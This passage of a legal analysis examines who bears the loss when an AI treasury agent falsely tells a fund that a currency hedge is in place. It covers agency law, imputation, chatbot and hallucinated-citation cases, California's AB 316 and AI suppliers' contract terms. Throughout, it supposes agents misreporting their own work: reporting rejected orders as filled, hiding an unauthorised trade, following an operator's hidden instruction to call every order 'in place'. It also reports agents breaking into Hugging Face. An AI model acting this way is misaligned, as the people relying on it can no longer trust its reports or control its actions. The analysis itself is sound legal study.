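If the operator is the fund's agent, these cases are easier to prove than a random error. People at the operator wrote the instruction, so a court can judge their conduct without deciding what a program knew or wanted. Section 8.02 forbids an agent to take a benefit from a third party in connection with the principal's transactions without the principal's consent. The fund could claim the commission as well as its loss. If the AI is only a tool, the same instruction is an undisclosed product feature, and the fund must show that the operator promised something else.

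Some hidden instructions are harmless or necessary, such as those operators use to stop agents from helping with fraud. *Agents Aren't Agents* concludes that an AI agent can never be completely loyal to its user, because trainers, operators and users all impose rules on it. That standard of loyalty is too strict, since it is higher than the one agency law sets for people.

 Even a human agent may refuse an illegal order, and a principal can accept a conflict of interest once it knows about it.

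Disclosure would therefore solve much of the problem. Kolt discusses a duty to tell users about facts that might create a conflict of interest. To support that duty, an AI agent would be presumed disloyal unless it could explain how its actions served the user. An explanation written by the agent that made the false report would be weak evidence, so a court would also want the operator's instructions and logs. *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that companies facing liability may respond by discarding their logs.

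### Duties for software that is not a person

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes that the law impose duties directly on AI agents without giving them the rights of a person. Designers would have to build agents that refuse to break the law even when their principals tell them to. The proposal focuses on high-stakes settings such as government, and on core parts of criminal and constitutional law. The paper argues that current models can already read laws in ordinary language and reason about them, so programmers would not need to translate statutes into code one rule at a time, as earlier scholars had imagined.

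A duty to report truthfully to one's own principal is not closely related to those concerns, but section 8.11 could be one of the laws that an agent has to follow. A court could then compare the agent's records with its report. If the records include the rejection but the report omits it, the AI would have breached its duty, whether or not any engineer was careless.

This requires a test for what an AI agent "knows", which Kolt calls an open scientific question. Imputation, the rule that treats a principal as knowing what its agent knows, requires the same test. The hedge case is fairly easy because the bank's message is in the log, and a court could treat the agent as knowing whatever it received during the task. It would be harder to say that an agent knew a fact on page 300 of a file it had opened but only partly processed.

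The larger problem for the fund is that software that owes a duty of candor still cannot pay 2 million dollars. The proposal would mainly help before the loss, by giving designers a standard to build to and regulators something to test.

To compensate the fund, the law would also have to make a company liable for the AI's breach, much as employers are liable for their employees' torts. Courts usually limit that liability to acts within the scope of the job. *Agents Aren't Agents* objects that this test makes little sense for software, which does not get drunk or run personal errands at work. The paper would treat everything the AI does as within the scope of its work and hold the provider fully responsible. But some versions of the employer analogy treat the user as the employer. The fund would then be liable to outsiders for its agent's misconduct and gain no claim against the operator.

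Desai and Riedl prefer a voluntary route to a similar result. They want developers to train models for loyalty as well as the usual helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and they suggest that legislatures might protect companies that pass rigorous tests. Such protection could hurt deployers. If a fund's treasury agent passed the tests but still misreported one order in 1,000, the operator might owe the fund nothing for a misreported order that cost it 2 million dollars.

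### Limited legal personhood

A legislature could also make an AI agent a legal person for limited purposes, as it does with corporations. Lawrence Solum examined the idea in a 1992 article. Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued in a 2011 book that the law would eventually need it as artificial agents became more independent. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons", but the Commission did not propose this.

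Agency law would need little change, because the Restatement's definition of a person includes any entity with the legal capacity to hold rights and incur obligations. If a statute gave the treasury agent that capacity, the fund could sue it under the same sections it would use against a human dealer.

*Agents Aren't Agents* argues that an AI agent would be a poor legal agent even if it were a legal person, because developers and operators would keep giving it rules that conflict with its user's wishes. It is also unclear which program would be the person, since an operator may run thousands of copies of one model and replace the model every few months. Desai and Riedl mainly fear that personhood would shield companies from liability by giving a statutory basis to the defense that Air Canada tried to use.

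The numbers in the hedge case support that fear. Suppose the statute required the operator to give each treasury agent 100,000 dollars of its own and made the agent alone liable. The fund would recover at most 5 percent of its loss, less than the 6 percent it could recover under the cap in the operator's contract. To pay in full, the agent would need 2 million dollars in capital or insurance, and the operator would presumably pass that cost on in its fees. A legislature that wanted full compensation could require the operator to carry the insurance without making the agent a legal person.

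## Is a deployer excused because its own agent deceived it?

When the fund manager wrote to its investors, it honestly believed that the hedge was in place because its own agent had misled it. The investors' claim will probably fail if they have to prove intent to deceive, but it may well succeed if they have to prove only carelessness, because the manager could have looked for the bank's confirmation before it sent the letter.

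### Actual and apparent authority

When the manager signs the letter, it makes the statement itself, so the investors can sue over it without relying on agency law. If the agent speaks to investors directly, for example by answering "yes" when one asks on the fund's website whether the currency risk is hedged, they would need agency law and would have to show that the agent had authority to speak for the fund.

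Under the Restatement of Agency, an agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, from the principal's words or conduct, that the principal wants it to do the act. It has apparent authority if the principal's own words or conduct lead a third party to reasonably believe that it acts for the principal. A private limit on the agent's powers removes actual authority, but apparent authority remains if the third party had no reason to know of the limit.

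Suppose again that the treasury agent had bought a riskier contract and hidden it from the manager. The manager never wanted that contract, so the agent had no actual authority to buy it. But the manager had given the agent trading credentials, and the selling bank saw an ordinary order from the fund's account. The bank could probably enforce the contract. The agent's lie to the manager would make no difference, because the bank knew nothing about it.

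A principal can also become bound by an unauthorized act afterward, by ratifying it. According to the law firm Venable in *Rogue AI Agents Won't Be Testifying—You Will*, this happens if the principal accepts the act or its benefits while knowing the material facts. A manager that leaves the position open for a month because it believed the report has therefore not ratified the position. Silence after it learns the truth may count as acceptance, so it should object quickly.

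Venable adds that US courts have not squarely decided how these doctrines apply to AI agents. This matters less for contracts, because the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, allows "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no individual was aware of what the programs did. For false statements, the nearest rule is section 7.08 of the Restatement, which makes a principal liable, even if it did nothing wrong, when an agent with apparent authority commits a tort such as misrepresentation in dealing with a third party. A court would have to extend this rule to software or reach the same result on other grounds.

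### The chatbot that misled a customer

The Civil Resolution Tribunal in Canada took a different approach in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. Its answer, which contradicted the airline's policy, was that a passenger could travel first and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue.

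The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, treated the case as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made a false statement, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that a loss followed. Rivers found the duty in the commercial relationship between a service provider and a consumer. He did not discuss authority. He regarded the chatbot as part of the airline's website and therefore attributed its statements to the airline.

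Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the right answer on its website, and the chatbot's reply did include a link to the correct page. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. The airline had given him no information about the kind of chatbot it used, and he found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot's answers accurate. He awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees. A deployer that could produce test results and error logs would have more evidence to offer on whether it took reasonable care.

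*Moffatt* is more famous than its legal weight warrants. It was a small claim in which Moffatt had no lawyer and an employee represented the airline, and the tribunal's decisions do not bind courts. In a message to other academics, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the law professor Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analyzed the problem only superficially. But Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the result as an incremental step from earlier law, which already held people liable for their pre-programmed automated tools.

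Moffatt v. Air Canada supports the fund's investors if the agent gives them a false answer. But Air Canada knew its own policy, so the case leaves open whether a deployer has been careless if its agent deceived it too. The manager could say that it paid a specialist for the report and had no warning that the report was wrong. The investors could reply that the manager could have checked with the bank, while they, unlike Moffatt, had no link to check the answer against.

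### Lawyers and consultants who were fooled first

Lawyers who file citations invented by an AI are in a position closer to the fund manager's, because the AI deceived them before they misled anyone else. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger's lawyers filed a brief citing decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT had assured him it was.

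Judge P. Kevin Castel, of the federal court in Manhattan, jointly fined Schwartz, his firm and the colleague who signed the brief 5,000 dollars. The lawyers' initial mistake was careless, but Castel found bad faith mainly in what they did after they were warned. The airline's lawyers had reported that they could not find the cases, yet Schwartz and his colleague kept defending them and gave the court "opinions" that ChatGPT had written. Castel remarked that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the truth sooner. A fund manager's position would change in the same way if an investor or the bank questioned the hedge and the manager simply asked the agent again.

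Courts became stricter as the problem became better known. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), Judge Anna Manasco of the federal court in northern Alabama thought fines were not deterring lawyers. She publicly reprimanded three lawyers over citations that one of them had obtained from ChatGPT, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. The other two had not used ChatGPT, but they had put their names to the filings. She did not sanction their firm, Butler Snow, because it had taken reasonable steps to prevent this misuse.

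A California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 in *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), after finding that 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. He said he had written the brief himself and used ChatGPT to improve it, without knowing it would add invented material. The court held that lawyers must personally read and verify every authority they cite. It also refused to award legal fees to the other side, whose lawyers had not noticed the fabrications either. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), the federal Fifth Circuit appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and said ignorance of AI's risks was no longer an excuse.

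These rulings rest partly on rules that apply only in court. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer's signature certifies that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry, which the lawyer cannot delegate to software. No general rule treats a signature on a business letter the same way. But the judges' practical reasoning also applies outside court. Looking up a citation or a trade confirmation takes minutes, and when checking is that easy, it is hard to call an unchecked statement reasonable. A deployer would have a much better argument if it had no independent way to check because the only record was in the operator's system.

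A client may settle the matter without a lawsuit. In 2025 Deloitte Australia charged the federal employment department about 440,000 Australian dollars for a report on the computer system that penalizes welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited publications that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. The department published a corrected version in October, which disclosed that Deloitte had used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

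The department said that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed. If so, its main loss was the careful work it had paid for and not received, and a partial refund was a sensible remedy. A partial refund would not be enough for an investor who bought into an unhedged fund, because the currency loss may be many times the manager's fee. Deloitte also had to answer to its client whether or not it had a claim against the model's supplier.

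### California's AB 316

California Civil Code section 1714.46 bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" from asserting that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff." The statute became law on October 13, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). It has applied since January 1, 2026.

The section covers developers, operators and deployers. If an investor sued the fund manager in California, the manager could not defend itself by saying that the agent had acted on its own. If the fund sued the operator, the operator could not use that defense either, because the section protects any plaintiff, not only third parties.

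But the section removes a defense without creating a claim. The plaintiff must still prove, for example, that the defendant owed a duty and was careless. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition narrow, and the rest of the text supports that reading, because defendants may still present any other defense, including evidence on causation and foreseeability. According to the legal database AGORA, they may also present evidence that other people or companies were at fault.

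An operator could therefore no longer argue that it is not responsible because the agent decided to misreport. It could still argue that it tested the agent on thousands of orders and could not have foreseen the error, or that the manager ignored the bank's confirmation. A court may find it hard to separate the barred argument from the claim that the error was unforeseeable, because a defendant making that claim will usually point to how unpredictably the model behaved.

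If the fund had a valid negligence claim and a jury put 30 percent of the fault on its manager, comparative fault would reduce the fund's damages from 2 million dollars to 1.4 million. An investor who sued the manager could collect the whole sum from the manager, even if the jury put most of the fault on the operator, because California makes negligent defendants jointly liable for economic losses. The manager would then have to seek the operator's share from the operator, and the liability cap might limit how much the manager could recover.

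### The FTC chairman on "rogue" agents

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, made a broader version of the same point at a Reuters event in Austin on September 25, 2026. OpenAI's agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Ferguson objected to describing agents as independent actors. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," he said, nobody asks what to do about the tool (quoted by Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*). According to Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, Ferguson also claimed that when companies had described a system as out of control, audit trails later showed it doing what it had been told.

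His remark fits the hacking cases better than it fits the hedge case. In the hedge case, the manager told the agent to buy protection and, by implication, to report honestly, and the agent did neither. When a deployer receives a false account, its complaint is that the tool did not follow instructions, and the audit trail would confirm this.

Ferguson's statement is also not law, as Brinsa points out. Ferguson was describing how he would use existing powers, and he had previously taken a narrower view of AI companies' liability. In 2024 he dissented from the FTC's case against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, because he thought a supplier should not be liable merely because customers could misuse its product. The FTC withdrew its order against Rytr in December 2025. On the day he dissented, however, he supported a case against DoNotPay for deceiving consumers about what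 its AI could do. An operator that advertises accurate reports while knowing they are often false looks more like DoNotPay than Rytr.

The FTC has since opened an investigation of AI developers. The Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* calls it the first official US enforcement action to examine rogue agents. The agency can act against deceptive practices without proving intent to deceive, so a deployer that repeats its agent's false claims to consumers cannot count on being excused because it believed them. But only the FTC can enforce the statute against those practices, so neither the fund nor its investors could sue under it for their losses.

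The excuse is more likely to succeed under laws that do require intent. Zweifel-Keegan describes Senate testimony by Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, who agreed that agents do not act independently of their creators. But Ohm warned that US hacking law is poorly suited to agents because it depends on whether a person gained access intentionally.

### Does the deployer know what its agent knew?

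Imputation can defeat a deployer's claim that it did not know the facts. Under section 5.03 of the Restatement, a principal is treated as knowing a fact that its agent knows or has reason to know, if the fact is material to the agent's duties. This applies even if the agent did not tell the principal. The rule stops a firm from using an agent to do its business and then claiming ignorance of what the agent learned.

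If a human dealer had seen the bank's rejection and hidden it, the law would generally treat the fund as knowing that the order had failed. The fund could not then sue the bank by claiming to have believed the bank was bound. Its investors could also argue that the fund knew the letter was false. Securities fraud raises a separate dispute about whose state of mind counts as the company's.

Before imputing a software agent's knowledge to its deployer, a court would have to decide whether software has any knowledge to impute. It can avoid that question for messages, because the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act generally treats an electronic message as received once it enters a system that the recipient has designated, in a form the system can process, even if no individual is aware of it. If the fund told the bank to send its replies to the treasury agent, the fund received the rejection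 when it reached the agent.

That rule does less to settle what the fund knew about facts nobody sent it. Suppose the agent worked out from account balances that the fund had posted too little collateral, and left this out of its report. A court would have to either treat the agent's intermediate calculations as the fund's knowledge or ask whether the manager had reason to look at them. Under the second approach, a court may find that the manager should have known if the calculations were logged in the manager's own dashboard, but that finding would be unfair if only the operator could read the logs.

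### The exception for an agent acting against its principal

Under the adverse-interest exception in section 5.04 of the Restatement, a court does not impute an agent's knowledge to the principal if the agent acts against the principal, "intending to act solely for the agent's own purposes or those of another person." For example, a bookkeeper who steals from a firm will not report the theft, so it would be unreasonable to treat the firm as knowing about it.

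Despite the exception, a court still imputes the agent's knowledge to the principal if that is necessary to protect a third party who dealt with the principal in good faith, or if the principal ratified the agent's conduct or knowingly kept a benefit from it. So even if a human dealer had hidden the rejection to protect a bonus, the exception might not help the fund against a bank that dealt in good faith.

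Read literally, the exception can never apply to a treasury agent, which has no bonus to protect and no purposes of its own that the law recognizes. Deployers would then be worse off with software than with people, because a firm could avoid being treated as knowing what a thieving employee knew, but would always be treated as knowing the information held by an AI agent that concealed a loss.

A court could avoid this problem by judging the agent's conduct by objective standards, as Ayres and Balkin propose for other questions of intent. It would ask whether a human who sent the same report, with the same information, would have been acting against the principal. This test would cover an agent that hid an unapproved trade. It might not cover the missing hedge, because a human dealer could have misread the bank's reply or reported too early without being disloyal. The exception concerns agents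 with a reason to hide the truth, so a high error rate alone would not trigger it.

The words "those of another person" offer a second way if the false report served the operator or the developer. The hidden instruction to describe every submitted order as "in place" would fit, because people at the operator wrote it for their own purposes.

The case against the developer would usually be weaker. Suppose it trained its model on ratings from people who preferred reports of success, and the model learned to report success too readily. The developer may have gained from a product that customers liked, but that does not show intent, and no one at the developer meant to mislead this fund. The word "solely" is a further obstacle, because the agent was also trying to carry out the manager's task. The fund could answer that section 5.04 concerns a particular "transaction or matter", so the court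 should consider only the false report. That argument is reasonable if someone ordered the false wording, but much less so if the wording was an accident of training.

### Looking to the programmer instead

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal, the country's highest court, avoided attributing knowledge to software. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with an automated program. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut off its supply of outside prices. B2C2's program then sold ether for about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market rate, to customers whose positions the exchange was automatically closing. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

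Quoine argued that the buyers had traded under a mistake and that B2C2 knew it. Nobody at B2C2 had known about the trades as they happened, so the majority considered the programmer's state of mind. The Singapore Law Review's *Algorithmic Contracts* explains that the doctrine of mistake would apply if he had foreseen, or should have foreseen, that a buyer would be mistaken and had designed the program to exploit it. It would also apply if the person running the program later learned of the mistake and let the program keep running to profit from it. The relevant period ran from the programming until the contract was formed, according to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*. B2C2's programmer had chosen the price of 10 bitcoin as a fallback for when market data was missing, with no plan to exploit a buyer's mistake,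 and B2C2 won on the contract claim.

Jonathan Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the trades, and such a trader would have realized at once that something had gone badly wrong.

The majority's test helps the fund in the hedge example. Neither the engineers who built the agent nor the manager who ran it knew about the rejection, so under that test the fund did not know either. Mance's test counts against the fund, because anyone who read the bank's reply would have understood it. If the manager had already caught the agent making a false report and kept using it unchecked, the fund's position would be weaker even under the majority's test.

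*Quoine* is an uncertain guide for two reasons. First, B2C2's program was deterministic (it always gave the same output for the same input), so its programmer's thinking was good evidence of why it acted. Nobody at a developer writes the rule that makes a language model report a failed order as filled, and the trial judge expressly left software with something like "a mind of its own" for later cases. Second, B2C2's programmer worked for B2C2, whereas the treasury agent's programmers work for the operator or the developer. Imputing their knowledge to the fund would make a customer responsible for what its supplier knew and failed to disclose.

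### Turning the agent's knowledge against the deployer

If the deployer sues someone else over its loss, the defendant may raise imputation as a defense. The leading example is *Kirschner v. KPMG* (2010), from New York's highest court. Executives at Refco, a commodities broker, had hidden hundreds of millions of dollars in bad debts with sham loans. After Refco went bankrupt, a trustee for its creditors sued its outside professionals, including the accounting firm KPMG, for helping with the fraud or failing to detect it.

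The defendants imputed the executives' knowledge and conduct to Refco, which made Refco itself a wrongdoer. They then relied on *in pari delicto*, the doctrine that a court will not help one wrongdoer recover from another who is no more to blame. The trustee invoked the adverse-interest exception. By four votes to three, the court kept the exception narrow, limiting it to cases where the agent has totally abandoned the principal's interests, as in outright theft. A fraud that helps the company survive or attract investors does not qualify, even if it eventually ruins the company.

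Suppose the fund's auditor also failed to notice the missing hedge, and the fund sued the auditor for negligence. The auditor could argue that the fund already knew, because its treasury agent had received the rejection. The fund would struggle to show that the agent had totally abandoned its interests, since the agent was not stealing from it. The auditor might add that the fund benefited for a while, because the letter attracted new investors.

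The weak point in the auditor's argument is its first step. *Kirschner* concerned people who committed fraud, and *in pari delicto* is a defense against wrongdoers. A fund that carelessly repeated a false report has not defrauded anyone, and a court would more naturally reduce its damages for that carelessness than dismiss the claim. To bar the claim, the auditor would have to persuade the court that a program can have a guilty mind and that the fund is responsible for it.

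An operator would find the imputation defense harder to use. Under a comment to section 5.03, an agent cannot defend itself against its own principal by imputing its knowledge to that principal, because otherwise every dishonest agent could say that the principal had known all along. If the operator is the fund's agent, that comment defeats the defense. If the operator is only a supplier and the software only a tool, there is no agent whose knowledge a court could impute to the fund. The operator would have to argue that it merely supplied the software and that the software itself was the fund's agent, which contradicts the current rule that a program cannot be an agent.

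In practice the operator will probably do better with the simpler defense that the manager did not reasonably rely on the report.

In a suit against an auditor, the answer may also depend on the state. In *NCP Litigation Trust v. KPMG* (2006), New Jersey's Supreme Court refused to let an allegedly negligent auditor use imputation to bar a claim brought for the company's shareholders. In a 2010 case about a bankrupt hospital group, Pennsylvania's highest court denied the defense to an auditor that had secretly colluded with the company's officers, but left it available to one that had dealt with the company in good faith. An honest but careless auditor of the fund would therefore have a better chance of using the agent's knowledge against the fund in New York or Pennsylvania than in New Jersey.

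## Can the deployer recover its loss under contract or insurance?

The fund's most direct claim is against the operator, because the two have a contract. Under AI suppliers' published terms, that claim is probably worth at most 120,000 dollars and possibly much less, though large customers can negotiate better terms. Insurance is more likely to help the manager with investors' claims against it than to replace the 2 million dollars the fund lost.

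### What the standard terms offer

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* apply to businesses that use its models, including those that build agents on them. These terms took effect on June 17, 2025, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. OpenAI has a similar Services Agreement. The table shows its May 2025 version, but a newer one took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026). The comparison also includes two companies that sell finished agents. Salesforce's *Main Services Agreement* (2026) is the general contract for its online services, and Cognition's *Enterprise Terms of Service* (2026) cover Devin, an agent that writes software.

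| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Salesforce | Cognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of terms | June 17, 2025 | May 2025 | June 1, 2026 | January 15, 2026 |
| Accuracy of output | Customer must check facts | Customer must evaluate accuracy | No specific clause | Customer must check facts |
| Promise about performance | None | Service matches its documentation | Service matches its documentation | None |
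| Implied warranties | Disclaimed | Disclaimed | Disclaimed | Disclaimed |
| Indirect losses and lost profits | Excluded | Excluded, with exceptions | Excluded | Excluded |
| Cap on liability | 12 months' fees | 12 months' payments | 12 months' payments for the service at fault | 12 months' payments |
| Cap lifted for gross negligence | No | Yes | No | No |
| Supplier's indemnity | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Patent, copyright and trade secret claims |

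The accuracy clauses most weaken the claim of a deployer that relied on a false account. Anthropic requires its customers to acknowledge that nobody should rely on factual assertions in the output "without independently checking their accuracy", and to tell their own users so. An operator that builds on Claude therefore has to pass the warning on to the fund. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* lists three software contracts that repeat this warning almost word for word. "The hedge is in place" is a factual assertion, so a manager who signed such a contract agreed not to rely on it without checking.

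OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, go further for agents: the customer is responsible for its agents' actions, for reviewing those actions and for any transactions made on the customer's behalf. Under the terms, output from OpenAI's financial products is "for informational purposes only".

The fund can argue against these clauses that it paid for an agent that places trades and reports on them, and that such an agent is worth little if nobody is entitled to rely on its reports. A court might therefore read a general warning narrowly where the operator also made a specific promise. That promise should ideally be in the order form, which prevails over the standard terms in both the Salesforce and the Cognition contracts. A sentence there such as "the agent will report a trade as placed only after the bank confirms it" would help the fund more than most of the legal arguments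 below.

### None of the indemnities covers a false report

All four suppliers give an indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's losses or legal costs. Each applies only when a third party claims that the service or its output infringes intellectual property, for example by copying protected code. If investors sued the manager over the letter that listed the missing hedge, no supplier would have to pay for the manager's defense under these terms. The indemnities also wouldn't cover the fund's own 2 million dollar loss, because no third party is claiming that money from the fund.

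Even the copyright protection can exclude the agent's output. Cognition excludes claims arising from "Customer Data", which it defines to include the output. The software company IPsoft directly excludes infringement by output.

Some indemnities protect the developer instead. An operator that builds an application on OpenAI's models must cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim related to that application, and the cap does not apply to this obligation. If the fund had no contract with OpenAI and sued it over a treasury agent, the operator could therefore have to pay OpenAI's costs. This gives some support to the complaint in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), by the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, that developers use business contracts to push liability onto smaller firms. The group's model bill would void forced indemnities of this kind,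 but only for catastrophes such as a hundred deaths or a billion dollars of property damage.

### Express and implied warranties

A warranty is a promise about what the customer will get. A factual claim, description or demonstration by the seller creates an express warranty if it forms part of the bargain. A seller can breach a warranty without being careless.

OpenAI and Salesforce both warrant that their services will perform materially as the documentation describes. If an operator on similar terms had documented that its agent "shows the status returned by the bank", the false hedge report would be strong evidence of a breach. But under Salesforce's terms, the customer's only remedies for that breach are to terminate the contract and recover the fees prepaid for the rest of the term. A fund that had paid $120,000 for the year and terminated after eight months would get back $40,000,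 or 2 percent of its loss.

Cognition makes a more ambitious promise in *The AI Productivity Guarantee*. It estimates the hours of engineering work that Devin has saved an eligible customer, converts them to dollars and issues credits of up to 10 million dollars if the value is less than what the customer consumed. An operator could design a similar guarantee for accurate reports. But the credits give the customer more use of the product, which would not replace money lost on a currency.

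Implied warranties arise by law even if the seller made no promise. Under Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), the model law on sales that nearly every state has adopted, a merchant's goods must be fit for their ordinary purpose. If the seller has reason to know that the buyer needs them for a particular purpose and is relying on the seller's judgment, the goods must suit that purpose too. A treasury agent that reports rejected trades as filled would arguably fail both tests.

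Article 2 applies to goods, though, and lawyers have argued for decades about whether software counts as goods. In *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that it did, comparing a program on a disk to music on a compact disc. Other courts have treated custom programming as a service. When a contract mixes goods and services, most courts ask which predominates, and amendments to the UCC proposed in 2022 keep a version of that test.

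The *Advent* reasoning fits a hosted agent badly because the operator delivers no disk or copy of the program. The fund pays for work that the operator's system does each day, so a court would probably call the arrangement a service. The common law normally implies a promise to perform services with reasonable care, so the fund would have to prove that the operator was careless and could not rely on the bad result alone.

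The dispute has a long history but limited practical effect, because even a seller of goods may disclaim the implied warranties in conspicuous language. All four suppliers do so, mostly in capital letters. The dispute matters more if the operator drafted its disclaimer badly or if the fund wants to use the UCC's rules on failed remedies.

### The cap is a ceiling

If the cap holds, the fund bears at least 1.88 million dollars of its loss, and it may not recover even the full 120,000.

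All four contracts exclude consequential losses, which are the knock-on effects of a breach rather than the lost value of the promised performance. The fund would argue that the hedge was what it ordered. The operator would reply that it sold a software service, and that any gain on the hedge would have come from a separate contract with the bank. American courts often treat profits from a separate contract as consequential, so the operator's argument is good. If it succeeds, the fund may recover only part of its fee.

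Acting promptly would not avoid the problem either. Suppose the manager had discovered the rejection after a day and bought the same protection from another bank at a price 50,000 dollars worse. That difference is a cost of obtaining a substitute, which Anthropic, Salesforce and Cognition all exclude from their liability in some form.

The cap can also be lower than a year's fees, because these contracts base it on what the customer paid in the twelve months before the event, or a similar period. A fund that paid 10,000 dollars a month and lost its hedge after three months would have a cap of 30,000 dollars, and it would bear the remaining 1.97 million dollars of the loss itself.

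The cap on the developer's liability to the operator may be much higher. An operator with many customers might pay its developer 3 million dollars a year, and a cap equal to a year's fees would then more than cover this loss. But under terms like Anthropic's, the developer supplies its model "as is" and doesn't promise accuracy, so the operator would struggle to show a breach. It would then have to absorb whatever it owed the fund.

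### When a cap fails

US courts usually enforce liability caps between businesses, reasoning that the customer accepted the risk in return for a lower price. The exceptions depend on state law. Anthropic's and Salesforce's contracts apply California law for most American customers, and Cognition's apply New York law.

Fraud is the clearest exception. Section 1668 of California's Civil Code voids contracts that exempt a party from responsibility for its own fraud or willful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the state's Supreme Court held that the section also voids clauses that limit damages for willful injury. Under the ruling, businesses can still cap liability for an ordinary breach of contract, even a deliberate one, if the breach violates no separate legal duty. The fund would therefore need to prove deceit or another willful wrong by people at the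 operator.

In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), New York's highest court held that a party cannot use an exclusion, or a cap set at a nominal sum, to escape liability for gross negligence, which means carelessness so extreme that it approaches recklessness. A dispatcher at a fire-alarm company had disregarded signals from a burning Manhattan skyscraper, apparently because of a misunderstanding about whether the system was in service. The facts resemble those of the hedge case, in which the operator's system received the bank's rejection and failed to pass it on.

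One false report is unlikely to be enough to show gross negligence, however. In *Abacus Federal Savings Bank v. ADT* (2012), the same court held that a bank had adequately alleged gross negligence by two security companies. The companies had allegedly known for weeks or months that the bank's alarm was malfunctioning, but had neither investigated nor warned the bank. An operator would be in a similar position if its logs showed that its agent had reported dozens of rejected orders as filled, and it told no customers.

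The operator would then argue that 120,000 dollars is not a nominal sum. In *Matter of Part 60 Put-Back Litigation*, a 2020 ruling on mortgage securities, New York's highest court limited the gross negligence rule in contract cases to full exclusions and nominal caps. The court did not say what percentage of a loss is nominal, so the parties could dispute whether a 6 percent cap qualifies. In California, *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007) made releases from future gross negligence generally unenforceable, but the case concerned a child's death at a summer camp, so its effect on a cap between businesses is less certain.

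An OpenAI customer could avoid much of this argument because the May 2025 contract itself lifts the cap for "gross negligence or willful misconduct". ConductAtlas quotes the same exception from OpenAI's terms in 2026.

Unconscionability is a harder argument for a fund. A court must generally find both an unfair bargaining process and an unreasonably harsh term. Businesses sometimes win. In *A&M Produce v. FMC* (1982), a California appeals court refused to enforce a warranty disclaimer and a damages exclusion against a farming company that had bought a tomato-sorting machine. But a court would be less sympathetic to a fund manager with lawyers and a choice of suppliers than to a small firm that clicked "accept" on terms it could not change. The AI LEAD Act would also ban some liability limits if Congress passed it.

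If Article 2 applies, the fund can also argue that its limited remedy "failed of its essential purpose", for example because the operator promised to fix faults and never managed to. Courts disagree about whether the buyer can then recover consequential losses that the contract excludes. In *RRX Industries v. Lab-Con* (1985), the Ninth Circuit let a software buyer recover them because the supplier's default was so fundamental. In *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* (1980), the Third Circuit enforced a separate exclusion of those losses even though the promised repairs had failed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Salesforce have drafted their contracts so that at least some of the limits apply even if a remedy fails.

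Even a modest chance that the cap fails affects a settlement. If $p$ is that chance, $L$ the loss and $C$ the cap, the expected award is $pL+(1-p)C$, assuming that the fund proves its claim and the operator can pay. With a 20 percent chance, that is 496,000 dollars before legal costs, about four times the cap. Anthropic, OpenAI and Cognition all require arbitration, so much of this bargaining will stay private and few of these disputes will produce a public judgment.

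### When a sales claim becomes a misrepresentation

The fund might do better to sue over what the operator said to win the contract. That statement is separate from the agent's later report, and a person usually made or approved it.

Courts distinguish statements of fact from puffery, the vague praise that no sensible buyer treats as a promise. "Reliable, enterprise-grade reporting" is probably puffery, but "In testing, 99.9 percent of trade reports were correct" is a statement of fact. If the operator's tests had shown 97 percent, the true rate was 30 false reports per thousand instead of one, and a buyer could reasonably say that it would have declined the deal or checked every trade.

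Proving fraud is the surest way to recover more than the cap allows, but it is harder than proving negligent misrepresentation. The fund must show that the operator knew the figure was false or was reckless about its truth, that the operator meant the fund to act on it, and that the fund justifiably did so and suffered a loss as a result. For negligent misrepresentation, carelessness about the truth is enough, but New York courts also require a special relationship of trust, which an ordinary sale rarely creates. The economic loss rule, which blocks many tort claims for purely financial harm, may be another obstacle.

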